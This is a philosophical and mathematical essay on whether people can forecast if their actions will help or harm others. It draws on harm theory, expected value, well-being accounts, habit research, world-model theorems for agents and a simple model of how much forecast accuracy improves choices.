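# Predicting whether an action will help or harm other people

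## What is predicted when we predict benefit or harm

People who act for someone else's good rely on a forecast. A doctor who recommends an operation expects the patient to live longer, or in less pain, than without it. A government that pays for school meals expects the meals to benefit the children. Each forecast combines a factual claim about what the action will cause with an evaluative claim about whether those effects are good for the person affected. Decision theorists, moral philosophers and psychologists all study such forecasts, and none assumes that helpers can foresee outcomes clearly. Rosebury (2021), in *Informed Altruism and Utilitarianism*, treats imperfectly predictable outcomes as the normal condition of moral choice. The open questions are how reliable the forecasts can be, and what would still limit them if people knew far more than they do.

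Consider Ana, whose brother has an offer of a well-paid job in another city, a long way from his friends and family. He is undecided, and Ana must decide whether to urge him to accept. Her forecast splits into three questions:

1. What will happen if she urges him?
2. What would happen if she did not?
3. How good would each course of events be for him?

Ana may correctly predict that her brother will earn more and see less of his friends, but misjudge which matters more to his life. She may also confuse her own action with his. She controls only whether she urges him to take the job, and he might take it without her urging or turn it down because he dislikes being pushed.

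The second question is awkward because, if Ana speaks up, nobody will ever observe what would have happened had she kept quiet. The philosopher Catherine Wilson faces this problem when she looks back over her narrator's decisions. The narrator is sure that missing a train through carelessness was bad for her, and that hiding her passport in the refrigerator was good for her, since burglars then took all her other documents. She is unsure whether moving to one city rather than another made her life go better, because she knows what followed from the move she made and can only guess what would have followed from the other.

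### Benefit, harm and the baseline

Here, the *desirability* of an action means how much better or worse things go for the people it affects if the agent takes it than if she does not. A *benefit* is a positive difference the action makes to a person's life, compared with what would have happened otherwise, and a *harm* is a negative one. Decision theorists often use "desirability" in another sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), it means desirability according to the agent who is choosing. Ana would miss her brother, so his leaving might be undesirable to her in that sense even if it were very good for him. In the sense used here, her loss counts alongside his gain, because she is also one of the people affected.

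The definition of benefit and harm follows the counterfactual comparative account, which *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018) describes as probably the most widely held. An action harms a person overall if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. An action can therefore do a person some harm and still benefit her overall. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh) gives the example of a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal and receives a bonus for it. The injury is a *pro tanto* harm, meaning a harm in one respect, but scoring the goal may have benefited her overall. Similarly, if Ana's brother moves and is lonely for a year, his loneliness is not enough to determine whether the move harmed him overall.

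Ana has not acted yet, so she has to compare two hypothetical situations. Carlson uses the case of an escape from a labour camp to show which two. To find out whether escaping would benefit you, you compare your life after escaping with your life had you stayed in the camp, not with your actual life, in which you were never in a camp. Likewise, if Ana would speak up only because her brother had asked for her opinion, she should compare how he would fare if she answered with how he would fare if he asked and she said nothing.

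The account has trouble with cases in which another harm would have occurred if the action had not. Suppose you punch Carlson on the nose, and if you hadn't, someone would have hit him with a baseball bat. The punch left him better off than he would otherwise have been, so by the definition it was a benefit, which many people find plainly false. Carlson adds a problem that bears more directly on choice. A darts player can hit board 1 for $1,000 or board 2 for $100. A thin ring around board 1 pays $1,200, but she is not good enough to hit it at will. Suppose that if she hits board 1, she would otherwise have hit the ring, and that if she hits board 2, she would otherwise have missed everything. By the definition, hitting board 1 harms her and hitting board 2 benefits her, yet she has no reason to prefer board 2.

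Philosophers disagree about how much of the ordinary notion of harm survives this sort of case. Alastair Norcross holds that we can only compare specified alternatives, saying that an act is worse for someone than a second act and better than a third. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account against him, while Carlson doubts that a comparative version rescues it. Ana doesn't need to settle this dispute. She needs to know how urging her brother compares with her other options, such as saying nothing or helping him to visit the city first, and she can rank those whatever she decides to call a harm. But she does have to say which alternative she has in mind, because "It would be good for him if I urged him" is incomplete without one.

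### Chances and sizes

Ana will not be certain of any of this, so her forecast must assign probabilities to outcomes. The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a version for comparing two actions, which multiplies the difference between their values in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds up the results. Here is the brother's move with invented figures for how well his life would go.

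| | New employer prospers (75%) | New employer fails (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| He goes | 60 | 30 |
| He stays | 50 | 50 |
| Difference | +10 | −20 |

The expected value of going rather than staying is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. This is the value of the move, but Ana's question is about urging him to make it. Suppose her urging raises the probability of the move from 40% to 60% and has no other effect. Then the expected value of urging him is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and most likely it will make no difference.

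The *sign* of a difference (will he be better or worse off?) is easier to forecast than its *size*, but the sign alone can mislead. If a failed move left him at 10 instead of the 30 in the table, moving would still have a three-in-four chance of benefiting him, but its expected value would be 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5. A sister who considered only the more likely sign would be encouraging a move that, on average, would leave him worse off.

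Both sets of figures rank a successful move first, staying second and a failed move third, so Ana cannot work out an expected value from her brother's ranking alone. She also needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in value to him. Decision theorists have a standard way of measuring this, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. The method is to ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, the person would find exactly as attractive as the middle one. If Ana's brother would move for a two-in-three chance of success but for nothing less, the first set of figures fits him. If he would need at least a four-in-five chance, the second set does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a scale supplies no common unit for setting one person's gain against another's loss. If the move would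 also hurt their mother, Ana needs a further assumption to weigh her mother's loss against her brother's gain.

Expected value is the prevailing standard for choice under uncertainty, but it is contested, and two of the objections could apply to Ana's case. She may have only a vague sense that the employer might fail, with no precise probability, and she may doubt that a career and a circle of old friends can be measured on the same scale.

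A forecast stated as a probability should also be judged as one, so a single unlikely outcome doesn't show that it was unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results, gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Moral philosophers argue over whether Alice acted wrongly, but her forecast was reasonable because bus journeys very rarely end that way. Wilson also accepts this kind of uncertainty in her own planning. She roughly guesses that going to medical school raises a person's chance of becoming a practising doctor from close to zero to perhaps 50%, which is worth knowing even though the outcome remains very uncertain.

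### What is good for a person

The figures in the table stand for how well the brother's life goes for him, and philosophers disagree about what that consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into three families. Hedonists identify well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, which suggests that people care about more than how things feel. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. One counterexample is an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener, though he might have done better there. According to objective list theories, certain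 things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or want them. Critics find this elitist because it seems to allow that something can be good for a person who neither likes it nor wants it.

Ana must predict something different under each account. If she is a hedonist, she would try to predict her brother's moods over the coming years. On a desire theory, she would need to know what he wants, which may change once he has moved, and whether the new city will provide it. On an objective list theory, she would ask about his friendships and achievements, and could in principle answer without knowing how he will feel about them. Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, takes a position close to desire theory. He defines goals as the standards by which people evaluate how things turn out, and altruism as the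 aim that other people achieve theirs, so someone who hates Berlioz can still benefit a friend by giving them a Berlioz recording. He also treats a conflict between a person's choices and his goals as evidence that the choices are mistaken. On that view, the brother's reluctance to go would not prove that going is bad for him.

The accounts of well-being agree in simple cases. Wilson knows that a starving person would be better off with food, and that someone stumbling around without his glasses would be better off finding them, and no theory of well-being is likely to change her mind. The job offer is harder because it involves a trade-off between different kinds of good.

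### Three levels of knowledge

"You cannot predict whether he will be better off there" can mean at least three things, depending on how much knowledge the speaker has in mind. *Present knowledge* is what people know now. *Obtainable knowledge* is what better data and methods could reveal. *Complete knowledge* is every fact and every law of nature, together with unlimited computation.

The same discussion of consequentialism uses one family's mishaps to show why the level matters. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he has not looked at it properly. His son Don feeds rotten meat to his little sister without knowing that it can make people sick. Neither foresees the illness, but Bob could have by looking, and anyone who knew more about food than Don could have warned him. By contrast, no inquiry Alice could reasonably have made would have revealed the bus accident, though someone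 who knew the condition of every vehicle and driver on the road might have foreseen it.

Like Bob, Ana may not know some things that she could try to find out, such as whether the new employer is solvent or how people who make such moves usually fare. Rosebury thinks she should try, because he holds that a well-meant act is morally right only if the agent has gathered as much knowledge as one can reasonably expect in the circumstances. Meeting this standard would give her some of the knowledge she could obtain, but far from complete knowledge.

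Wilson imagines choosing among a hundred flats that differ in attractiveness and rent, and she is not persuaded that there is a single best flat that even an omniscient God could identify. She suspects that there is also no best choice between whole courses of life, such as the two cities. This is a much stronger claim than that she lacks information, yet she happily relies on likelihoods in her ordinary decisions. A person can consistently believe that Ana could make a useful forecast by next week and that some questions about what is good for her brother have no answer.

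### Two arguments

The dispute about whether people can foresee benefit and harm to others comes down to two short arguments. A sceptic reasons from the record of mistakes:

1. People who try to help others often misjudge what their actions will do, and cause harm.
2. If anyone could predict these effects, people who sincerely wanted to help would not go wrong so often.
3. So nobody can predict whether an action will help or harm another person.

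Many writers accept the first premise but don't draw the conclusion. Rosebury grants that people who mean to help others often make serious mistakes and do more harm than good, and he agrees with Jeremy Bentham that people generally judge their own interests better than others do. He infers that helpers should be careful and well informed, and should sometimes leave people alone. Wilson finds no fixed rule about who judges better, since strong feelings can blind a person to facts that a detached observer sees.

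The sceptic's opponent starts from what it is to act for a goal:

1. Someone who acts for a goal chooses one action over another because she expects it to serve the goal better.
2. That expectation is a prediction about what the actions will cause.
3. So anyone who acts for goals, including the goal of helping someone, already treats such predictions as possible.

The opponent can add that Ana can't avoid forecasting. Wilson observes that putting off a decision is a way of deciding, and if Ana says nothing because silence seems safer, she has predicted the effects of silence.

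The sceptic and the opponent can agree that Ana has expectations about her brother and that such expectations are often wrong. They disagree about what the mistakes prove, and about whether acting for a goal involves predicting anything.

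## Whether acting for a goal requires prediction

The opponent's first premise, that people who act for a goal choose what they expect to serve it best, describes Ana well enough if she thinks about her brother's job offer. It doesn't obviously describe everything that reaches goals. An agent can also correct its errors as it goes, or repeat whatever has worked before, and it isn't clear that it predicts anything in either case. Or it can plan with a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts which state follows each action. The opponent's case depends on how much people can help others without one.

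### Correcting errors

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, count behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour qualifies, but a clock's doesn't, because the hands aren't heading for any particular final position, even though people build clocks for a purpose. Much purposeful behaviour works by *negative feedback*, in which signals from the goal show how far off the agent still is, and the agent acts to reduce the gap.

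Feedback need not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, and Rosenblueth and colleagues saw no evidence that it predicts where a moving source will go. They describe a cat chasing a mouse as making a first-order prediction, because it runs towards where the mouse will be and extrapolates a single path to do so. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's.

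The opponent might reply that an amoeba isn't acting for a goal in the relevant sense because it doesn't choose anything. But this reply makes expectation part of the definition of acting for a goal, and it doesn't show that people who help others must act for a goal in that sense.

Ana could sometimes help the way the amoeba does. If her brother moves, she could phone him every Sunday and visit more often when he sounds lonely and less often when he doesn't, without foreseeing how his first year will go. But she does rely on her visits making him less lonely. If they made him lonelier, visiting more often in response would make the problem worse.

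Acting on feedback only works if the signals arrive in time. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement by what it sees, so it has to aim correctly beforehand. Ana has a similar problem when she urges her brother to accept the job, because he will have left his old job and city by the time she learns how the move has turned out. Corrections based on feedback can also overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. If Ana responds to every low mood by phoning more, and her brother responds to the calls by withdrawing, her corrections may overshoot in a similar way.

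### Stored values

An agent can also keep a score for each action and revise it after each attempt. Such a *stored value* guides choice without predicting particular outcomes. A standard rule for revising it is the temporal-difference update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of taking the next action a′ in the next situation s′. The number α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to later rewards; both are between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is the *prediction error*, which is how much better or worse things went than the old value implied.

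Suppose Ana often advises her friends, and their thanks are worth 10 to her. Nothing else follows, so the term with γ drops out. If α is 0.2 and the value of giving advice starts at zero, it rises to 2 after the first occasion, 3.6 after the second and about 8.9 after the tenth. Then she starts advising her brother, and the same value applies to him as to everyone else. He resents the advice, which is worth −10 to her each time. The value falls to 5.1, then to 2.1, and she keeps advising him until it drops below zero after the third conversation. She doesn't have to imagine the thanks or the resentment in advance. The value depends on what happened to her, not on whether the advice did anyone any good, though people can also learn from rewards they see others receive.

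The opponent could fairly call a stored value a forecast, since it estimates how much reward will follow. But it predicts only the amount of reward, not what will happen or why, so Ana couldn't use it to work out whether her brother would be lonely in a city where neither of them has lived.

Psychologists can tell the two kinds of choice apart by spoiling a reward after an animal has learned to work for it. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, describe this *outcome devaluation* procedure. Rats learn to press a lever for sweetened water. The experimenters then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea, so the rats no longer want it, and give them access to the lever again. Rats with only a little training don't press it, but rats with a lot of training still do.

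The nausea followed the water, not the pressing, so it did not change the stored value of pressing. That value could fall only if the rats pressed again and experienced the result, and experimenters usually withhold the water during the test to prevent this learning. A rat that predicts pressing will bring water can combine that prediction with its new dislike of the water and stop at once. The lightly trained rats behave as if they make this prediction, while the heavily trained ones behave as if they follow a stored value.

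Gęsiarz and Crockett call these the goal-directed and habitual systems, and add a third, the Pavlovian system, which produces inborn reflexes. Reflexes can be even harder to correct than habits. In one procedure, animals first learn that a signal means food, and approach it. The experimenters then change the rule so that food arrives only if the animal stays away from the signal. Animals keep approaching it for thousands of trials, even though doing so means they get no food.

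### The good regulator theorem

Amoebas and overtrained rats suggest that an agent can do quite well while knowing nothing about how its surroundings work. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed the opposite in a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps a system within desired bounds, such as a thermostat controlling a room's temperature. They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified copy of the system. If they were right, anyone who reliably kept another person out of trouble would have to contain a model of that person's circumstances.

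Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't establish that every good regulator is a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it shows only that some good regulators are models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *General agents contain world models*. On their reading, Conant and Ashby show, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its surroundings as orderly as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action rather than a random one, and then interpret this rule as a model. But a regulator that does the same thing in every state also follows a fixed rule, and it would be strange to say that it has a model of anything.

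Virgo and colleagues repair the claim by dropping the idea of a copy and asking whether an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to the agent. The observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if, from some suitable starting point, their combined state never leaves the good set.

A hypothetical thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24 degrees and on again at 20. Once this cycle is running, the heater is on only between 20 and 23 degrees and off only between 21 and 24, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is in the first range and "off" as the belief that it is in the second. These beliefs change as readings come in and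 are never false while the cycle continues. They can be vaguer than the evidence, because the definition allows an agent to forget. For example, a thermostat that has just registered 22 degrees while heating counts as believing only that the room is between 20 and 23.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it a certain kind of beliefs about its environment. These beliefs must update consistently with what the agent senses, and they must never allow for the agent's goal being unmet.

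The theorem holds for every good regulator because the model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is where it should be. A detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, satisfies the theorem too, so the opponent can't use it to show that helpers must predict anything in a substantial sense. Someone who sits with a grieving friend may help just by staying there, as a doorstop does.

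### What flexible success requires

Richens and colleagues, computer scientists at Google DeepMind, reach a stronger conclusion by asking more of the agent. It has to succeed at many different goals in the same environment, not just one. Their first theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and offers at least two actions.
- The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes.
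- Every state is reachable from every other by some sequence of actions.
- The agent observes the current state in full and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal up to a certain complexity, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*.

A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence, and n is the greatest depth at which the agent meets the standard. Theorem 1 then states that the agent's choices fully determine an estimate of every transition probability P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate satisfies

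error ≤ √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ)))

In this sense the agent contains a world model, whether or not its designers gave it one. The error in this model shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or learns to achieve longer goals.

The proof estimates a probability from the agent's choices between either-or goals, without examining the agent's internals. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.3. The agent may aim for the lamp to light at most k times in five presses, or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one or the other. When k is 0, "at most" has a 17% chance of success and "more than" has an 83% chance, so a competent agent chooses "more than". When k is 1, the chances are 53% and 47%, so the agent switches to "at most". The value of k at the switch is the median number of times the lamp lights in five presses, and dividing it by 5 gives 0.2, a rough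 estimate of the true probability. With fifty presses, the switch comes at 15, which gives 0.3. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at these points.

A goal of five presses has depth 11, because each press counts as one subgoal, its result counts as another, and the opening commitment adds one more. A goal of fifty presses has depth 101. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most √(0.42/9), or about 0.22, at n = 11, and at most √(0.42/90), or about 0.07, at n = 101.

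The guarantee is weak for rare events, and a small chance of serious harm is often what matters most when an agent is trying to help. If an action has a 1% chance of causing some disaster, the error bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat the disaster as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires.

Theorem 2 concerns agents whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, and the only bound on the error is 1, which any estimate of a probability meets. To be perfect at these goals, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve each one. If all the actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices carry no information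 about them. If the actions differ, a perfect agent's choice still shows which one is more likely to work. Such a ranking may be enough for a helper, though how accurate it has to be is a further question.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The estimates improved as the agents gained experience. At depth 50, the average error fell from about 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps to about 0.03 for agents trained on 10,000. The estimates improved even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The experiment shows that the method can recover a world model from behaviour. However, the agents had explicit world models from the start, so it doesn't show that an agent without one would have to develop one.

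In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) relaxes some of the assumptions and includes agents that choose at random. Their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin at every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, his formula gives a maximum error of about 0.57 at depth 11 and 0.11 at depth 101. He also shows that if an agent doesn't randomise, goals with just two alternative sequences are enough to recover the probabilities.

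The same guarantee holds when the agent can't fully observe its situation, which is surprising, because all the states might look alike to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can achieve them by wandering at random, perhaps without realising that it has succeeded. But it still has to know the real probabilities to make the first choice well, because the goals refer to real states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it could act optimally without knowing the underlying world. Ana may want her brother to be well, or she may want him to sound well on the phone, and she could achieve the second while knowing much less about his life.

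### What the theorems leave out

A world model in this sense describes which states follow which actions, but not how good those states are for anyone. Ana might know exactly how likely her brother is to keep the job, make friends or come home within a year, and still not know which of these futures would be best for him. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals and measure only whether it achieves them, so the theorem applies only to the factual part of Ana's forecast. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent uses its model to plan. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, which could be true even if the agent learned those choices as habits.

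The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also matters a lot here, because it excludes death and every other irreversible harm. The proof needs this assumption because the agent has to return to the same state and try the same action again, perhaps fifty times. A surgeon can't do that with a patient who has died on the table, and Ana can't send her brother to the new city fifty times from the same starting point. Cifuentes keeps the assumption. So neither result shows that a competent helper must be able to predict irreversible harm, or that helpers can't predict it.

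People also change, while the theorem assumes that an action's effects stay the same. If Ana's brother becomes more confident after his first few months away, the same advice may affect him differently.

### Helping by habit and reflex

Gęsiarz and Crockett propose that people help others through goal-directed planning, habit and Pavlovian reflexes, and that more than one of these systems may contribute to a single act. A person who has often gained something from being generous, such as a good reputation or the sense of having acted rightly, may in time become generous out of habit, without considering the consequences.

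Some of the evidence on charitable giving resembles outcome devaluation. In an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman, people could give part of a sum of money to charity, but the experimenters reduced their own $10 contribution by whatever the person gave, so the charity always received $10. Participants still gave away about 20% of their money. In other research, most people who were keen to donate wouldn't pay to find out which donations support charities efficiently.

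These people did not give because they predicted that their gift would benefit the charity, but they weren't necessarily acting out of habit. Economists explain such gifts by a "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving regardless of the result. Someone who gives because she expects this satisfaction is predicting how she will feel. Gęsiarz and Crockett speculate that the warm glow and the behaviour of overtrained rats may be the same process.

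A study of snap decisions provides better evidence of automatic helping. Schulz and colleagues asked people to choose between equal and unequal divisions of money, and gave some of them a second task that occupied their working memory. The distracted participants chose the equal division more often, regardless of how unequal the alternative was. The choices of participants without the second task depended much more on how much they stood to gain over the other person. This fits with habitual behavior, which doesn't depend on consequences. But as Gęsiarz and Crockett acknowledge, psychologists usually tie a habit to a particular action in a particular situation, and nobody yet knows how far a habit of helping carries over to new situations.

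People probably do much of their everyday helping, then, without predicting at the time whether it will benefit anyone. They hold doors open and hand back dropped gloves without thinking about it. These habits usually help because the same action keeps having the same effect. They go wrong when the effect changes, as when someone grabs a blind man's arm to steer him across a road he didn't want to cross. To avoid this mistake, the helper would have to think about what the man was trying to do.

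### Managing without predicting others

In *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device* (1996), the philosopher Adam Morton accepts that people know a lot about what others can and will do. But he doubts that decisions about other people rest largely on predictions of their specific actions, and he argues that social life doesn't require such predictions.

In one of his examples, Yolanthe and Bruno have arranged to meet at a station, but a strike has disrupted the trains. Yolanthe remembers that Bruno likes high places and knows that she likes optical curiosities, so she goes to the camera obscura above the gorge. She has chosen a place that would make sense to both of them without first predicting where he will go, and she won't be at all surprised if he isn't there. Similarly, a frightened child who runs to a parent expects only that the parent will respond to her fear. She doesn't predict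 whether the parent will stand still, come forward or head for safety.

Morton distinguishes predictions, which people gather before deciding, from expectations, which they form while deciding. He thinks people often have good reason to avoid relying on predictions. When two drivers, Rosemary and Basil, want the same parking space, what Basil does depends on what he thinks Rosemary will do, which depends on what he thinks she thinks he will do. Few drivers could work through this, and the reasoning gets harder when people care about each other's motives as well as the results. Shared norms and obvious solutions let people coordinate without this reasoning.

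This is a good argument about coordination, but it doesn't apply as easily to helping. Another of Morton's characters, Arthur, wants to please Zenaida, who spends hours tying bassoon reeds, so he has a carpenter build her a special stand for the work. Arthur doesn't know where she will put the stand or how often she will use it. But if he is right about her, he knows that it will please her, and Morton himself says that you can't please people unless you know what they want. Arthur doesn't need to predict most of Zenaida's actions because he can predict her reaction to the gift.

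Ana's position is partly like Yolanthe's and partly like Arthur's. If she and her brother talk the decision through, she doesn't need to predict what he will decide before she speaks. She can tell him what she knows, ask what worries him and let his answers shape what she says next. But if she urges him to go because she thinks the job would be good for him, she needs some idea of what his life there would be like.

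### How far the opponent's argument goes

The opponent's first premise isn't true of everything that reaches goals. Feedback or habit can guide an agent to a goal without any forecast, and people evidently help one another by habit too. The premise is much more plausible if the opponent limits it to deliberate choice. Ana is weighing an unfamiliar option whose effects she can't easily reverse, and she has no habit that fits. She can hardly choose *for her brother's sake* whether to urge him or keep quiet without some view about which would be better for him.

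Even then, this shows only that people who deliberately try to help treat such predictions as possible. They may be wrong, like a gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times. Theorem 1 gives the sceptic's opponent a better argument because it starts from success instead of intention. An agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must have a model of how its environment responds to its actions. If Ana were that good at changing other people's lives, and the theorem's assumptions held, the sceptic couldn't maintain that she had no ability to predict what her actions cause.

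The success of habits doesn't help the sceptic much either. If handing back a glove reliably pleases its owner, anyone who has seen this happen often enough could predict that it will please the next owner, even if the person handing it back doesn't make that prediction. The sceptic's opponent still needs evidence that people have this sort of success in cases like Ana's, and a way to judge from an action's effects whether it will be good for the person.

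## How accurate a forecast must be to improve a choice

Ana only needs to know which city would be better for her brother, and a forecast can get that right even if it misjudges how well his life would go in each. Suppose she expects his life to be worth 80 in the new city and 70 at home, and the true figures are 60 and 50. She has overrated both by 20 points, but she is right that the new city is better by 10. She can also be wrong about the difference some of the time. A forecast improves her choices if following it leaves people better off on average than the best rule she could follow without it, such as never interfering.

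How much a forecast improves choices depends on how accurate it is and on how interference usually turns out. A simple model separates these two factors. In the model, many people in Ana's position each decide whether to step into someone else's life. The true advantage of acting over not acting follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation 1, so one unit is a typical size for what is at stake. *Forecast accuracy*, written r, is the correlation between the predicted and the actual advantage. It runs from 0 for a useless forecast to 1 for a perfect one.

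### When acting helps as often as it harms

Take m = 0 first. Let z be the forecast, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true advantage is then rz + √(1−r²)e, where e is another standard normal quantity, independent of z, that stands for everything the forecast misses. Plot each case as a point, with z across and e upwards, and the points spread out evenly in every direction from the centre. Ana chooses wrongly when z and the true advantage have opposite signs. Those cases fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). At r = 0.3 the angle is about 72.5 degrees, so the wedges take up 145 of the 360 degrees and she is wrong 40% of the time. In general,

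chance of choosing rightly = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is about 60% at r = 0.3 and 70% at r = 0.6. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe the same conversion, due to Dunlap, for a different question: how often two randomly chosen people come in the same order on two measures. Fathers' and sons' heights correlate at about 0.4 in Karl Pearson's old data, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son about 63% of the time. A forecast with r = 0.3 is a weaker guide than that.

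The forecast is still useful. Given the forecast z, the advantage of acting averages rz, so Ana should act whenever z is positive. The positive half of a standard normal distribution has an average of 0.798, so she gains an average of 0.798r when she acts. She acts half the time, which makes her average gain over all cases 0.399r compared with never acting. With perfect foresight she would gain 0.399, and with a forecast of r = 0.3 she gains 0.120, or 30% of that. She is also more likely to be wrong when the choice matters less. She chooses correctly in about 74% of cases where acting would make a difference of two units either way, but in only 53% where the difference would be 0.2.

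Psychologists who select people by tests have long known that the gain can be proportional to r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, recalls his earlier proof that this correlation directly measures how efficiently a predictor selects, provided that predictions and outcomes have similarly shaped distributions and a linear relationship. But an employer with ten posts to fill has to hire ten people, whereas Ana can leave everyone alone. When interference does harm on average, having that option means her gain is no longer proportional to r.

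### When acting usually harms

Now let m = −0.5. Acting makes things worse in 69% of cases, and someone who always acted would lose half a unit each time. Given the forecast z, the advantage of acting averages m + rz, so Ana should act only when z exceeds −m/r. Averaging m + rz over the cases where she acts, and counting zero for the rest, gives her gain over never acting:

gain = rφ(m/r) + mΦ(m/r)

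Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the proportion of the distribution below that point.

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0: how often she acts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| m = 0: gain | 0.120 | 0.239 | 0.399 |
| m = −0.5: how often she acts | 5% | 20% | 31% |
| m = −0.5: gain | 0.006 | 0.068 | 0.198 |

The weak forecast now provides only 3% of the gain that perfect foresight would. Using it, Ana should act in fewer than one case in twenty, and when she does, she does good only about 55% of the time. The better forecast loses less and still provides about a third of the gain from perfect foresight.

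Given these figures, a flat rule against meddling can be wise even though forecasts carry some information. A helper with r = 0.3 gives up almost nothing by following the rule, and she avoids doing harm if she overrates her accuracy. Suppose her accuracy is 0.3 but she believes it is 0.6, and so acts in 20% of cases instead of 5%. She then loses an average of 0.017 per case, nearly three times what she would have gained by judging her accuracy correctly. When m = 0, the same overconfidence makes no difference, because she acts only when the forecast is positive, whatever she believes about r.

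The rule also applies when m is positive. If m were +0.5, always acting would gain 0.5 per case, and a forecast with r = 0.3 would add only 0.006. People who hand back dropped gloves out of habit therefore lose very little by not stopping to think. A weak forecast is most useful when experience doesn't already favour either acting or not acting.

### What a question is worth

Even if Ana thinks moving is as likely to be good for her brother as bad, urging him to move may be more likely to hurt him than help him. Suppose that the advantage of moving has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 points on the scale used earlier for his life. Her urging makes the move 20 percentage points more likely, so its average effect through the move is a fifth of that advantage, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If he also resents being pushed, and this lowers his score by 2 points, urging has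 a mean effect of −2 points. That is half a standard deviation below zero, so m = −0.5. With r = 0.3, the best use of her forecast gains him about 0.02 points, which hardly justifies the effort of calling him.

Ana could first ask him what he wants and what worries him. Suppose his answers would raise r from 0.3 to 0.6. The gain would then rise from 0.006 to 0.068 units, a difference of 0.062. At 4 points to the unit, asking is worth about 0.25 points, an eighth of how much being pushed would bother him. If the question itself would bother him by more than 0.25 points, Ana should not ask, and she should hardly ever urge him. If he didn't mind being pushed at all, m would be zero and asking would be worth about 0.48 points.

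When the average effect is harmful (m = −0.5), asking adds roughly half as much to her gain as it does when m = 0, but her ability to help depends on it far more. Asking multiplies her gain by eleven when m = −0.5, and only doubles it when m = 0. Someone who interferes without asking, in a setting where interference usually hurts, therefore gives up nearly all the good her judgement could have done.

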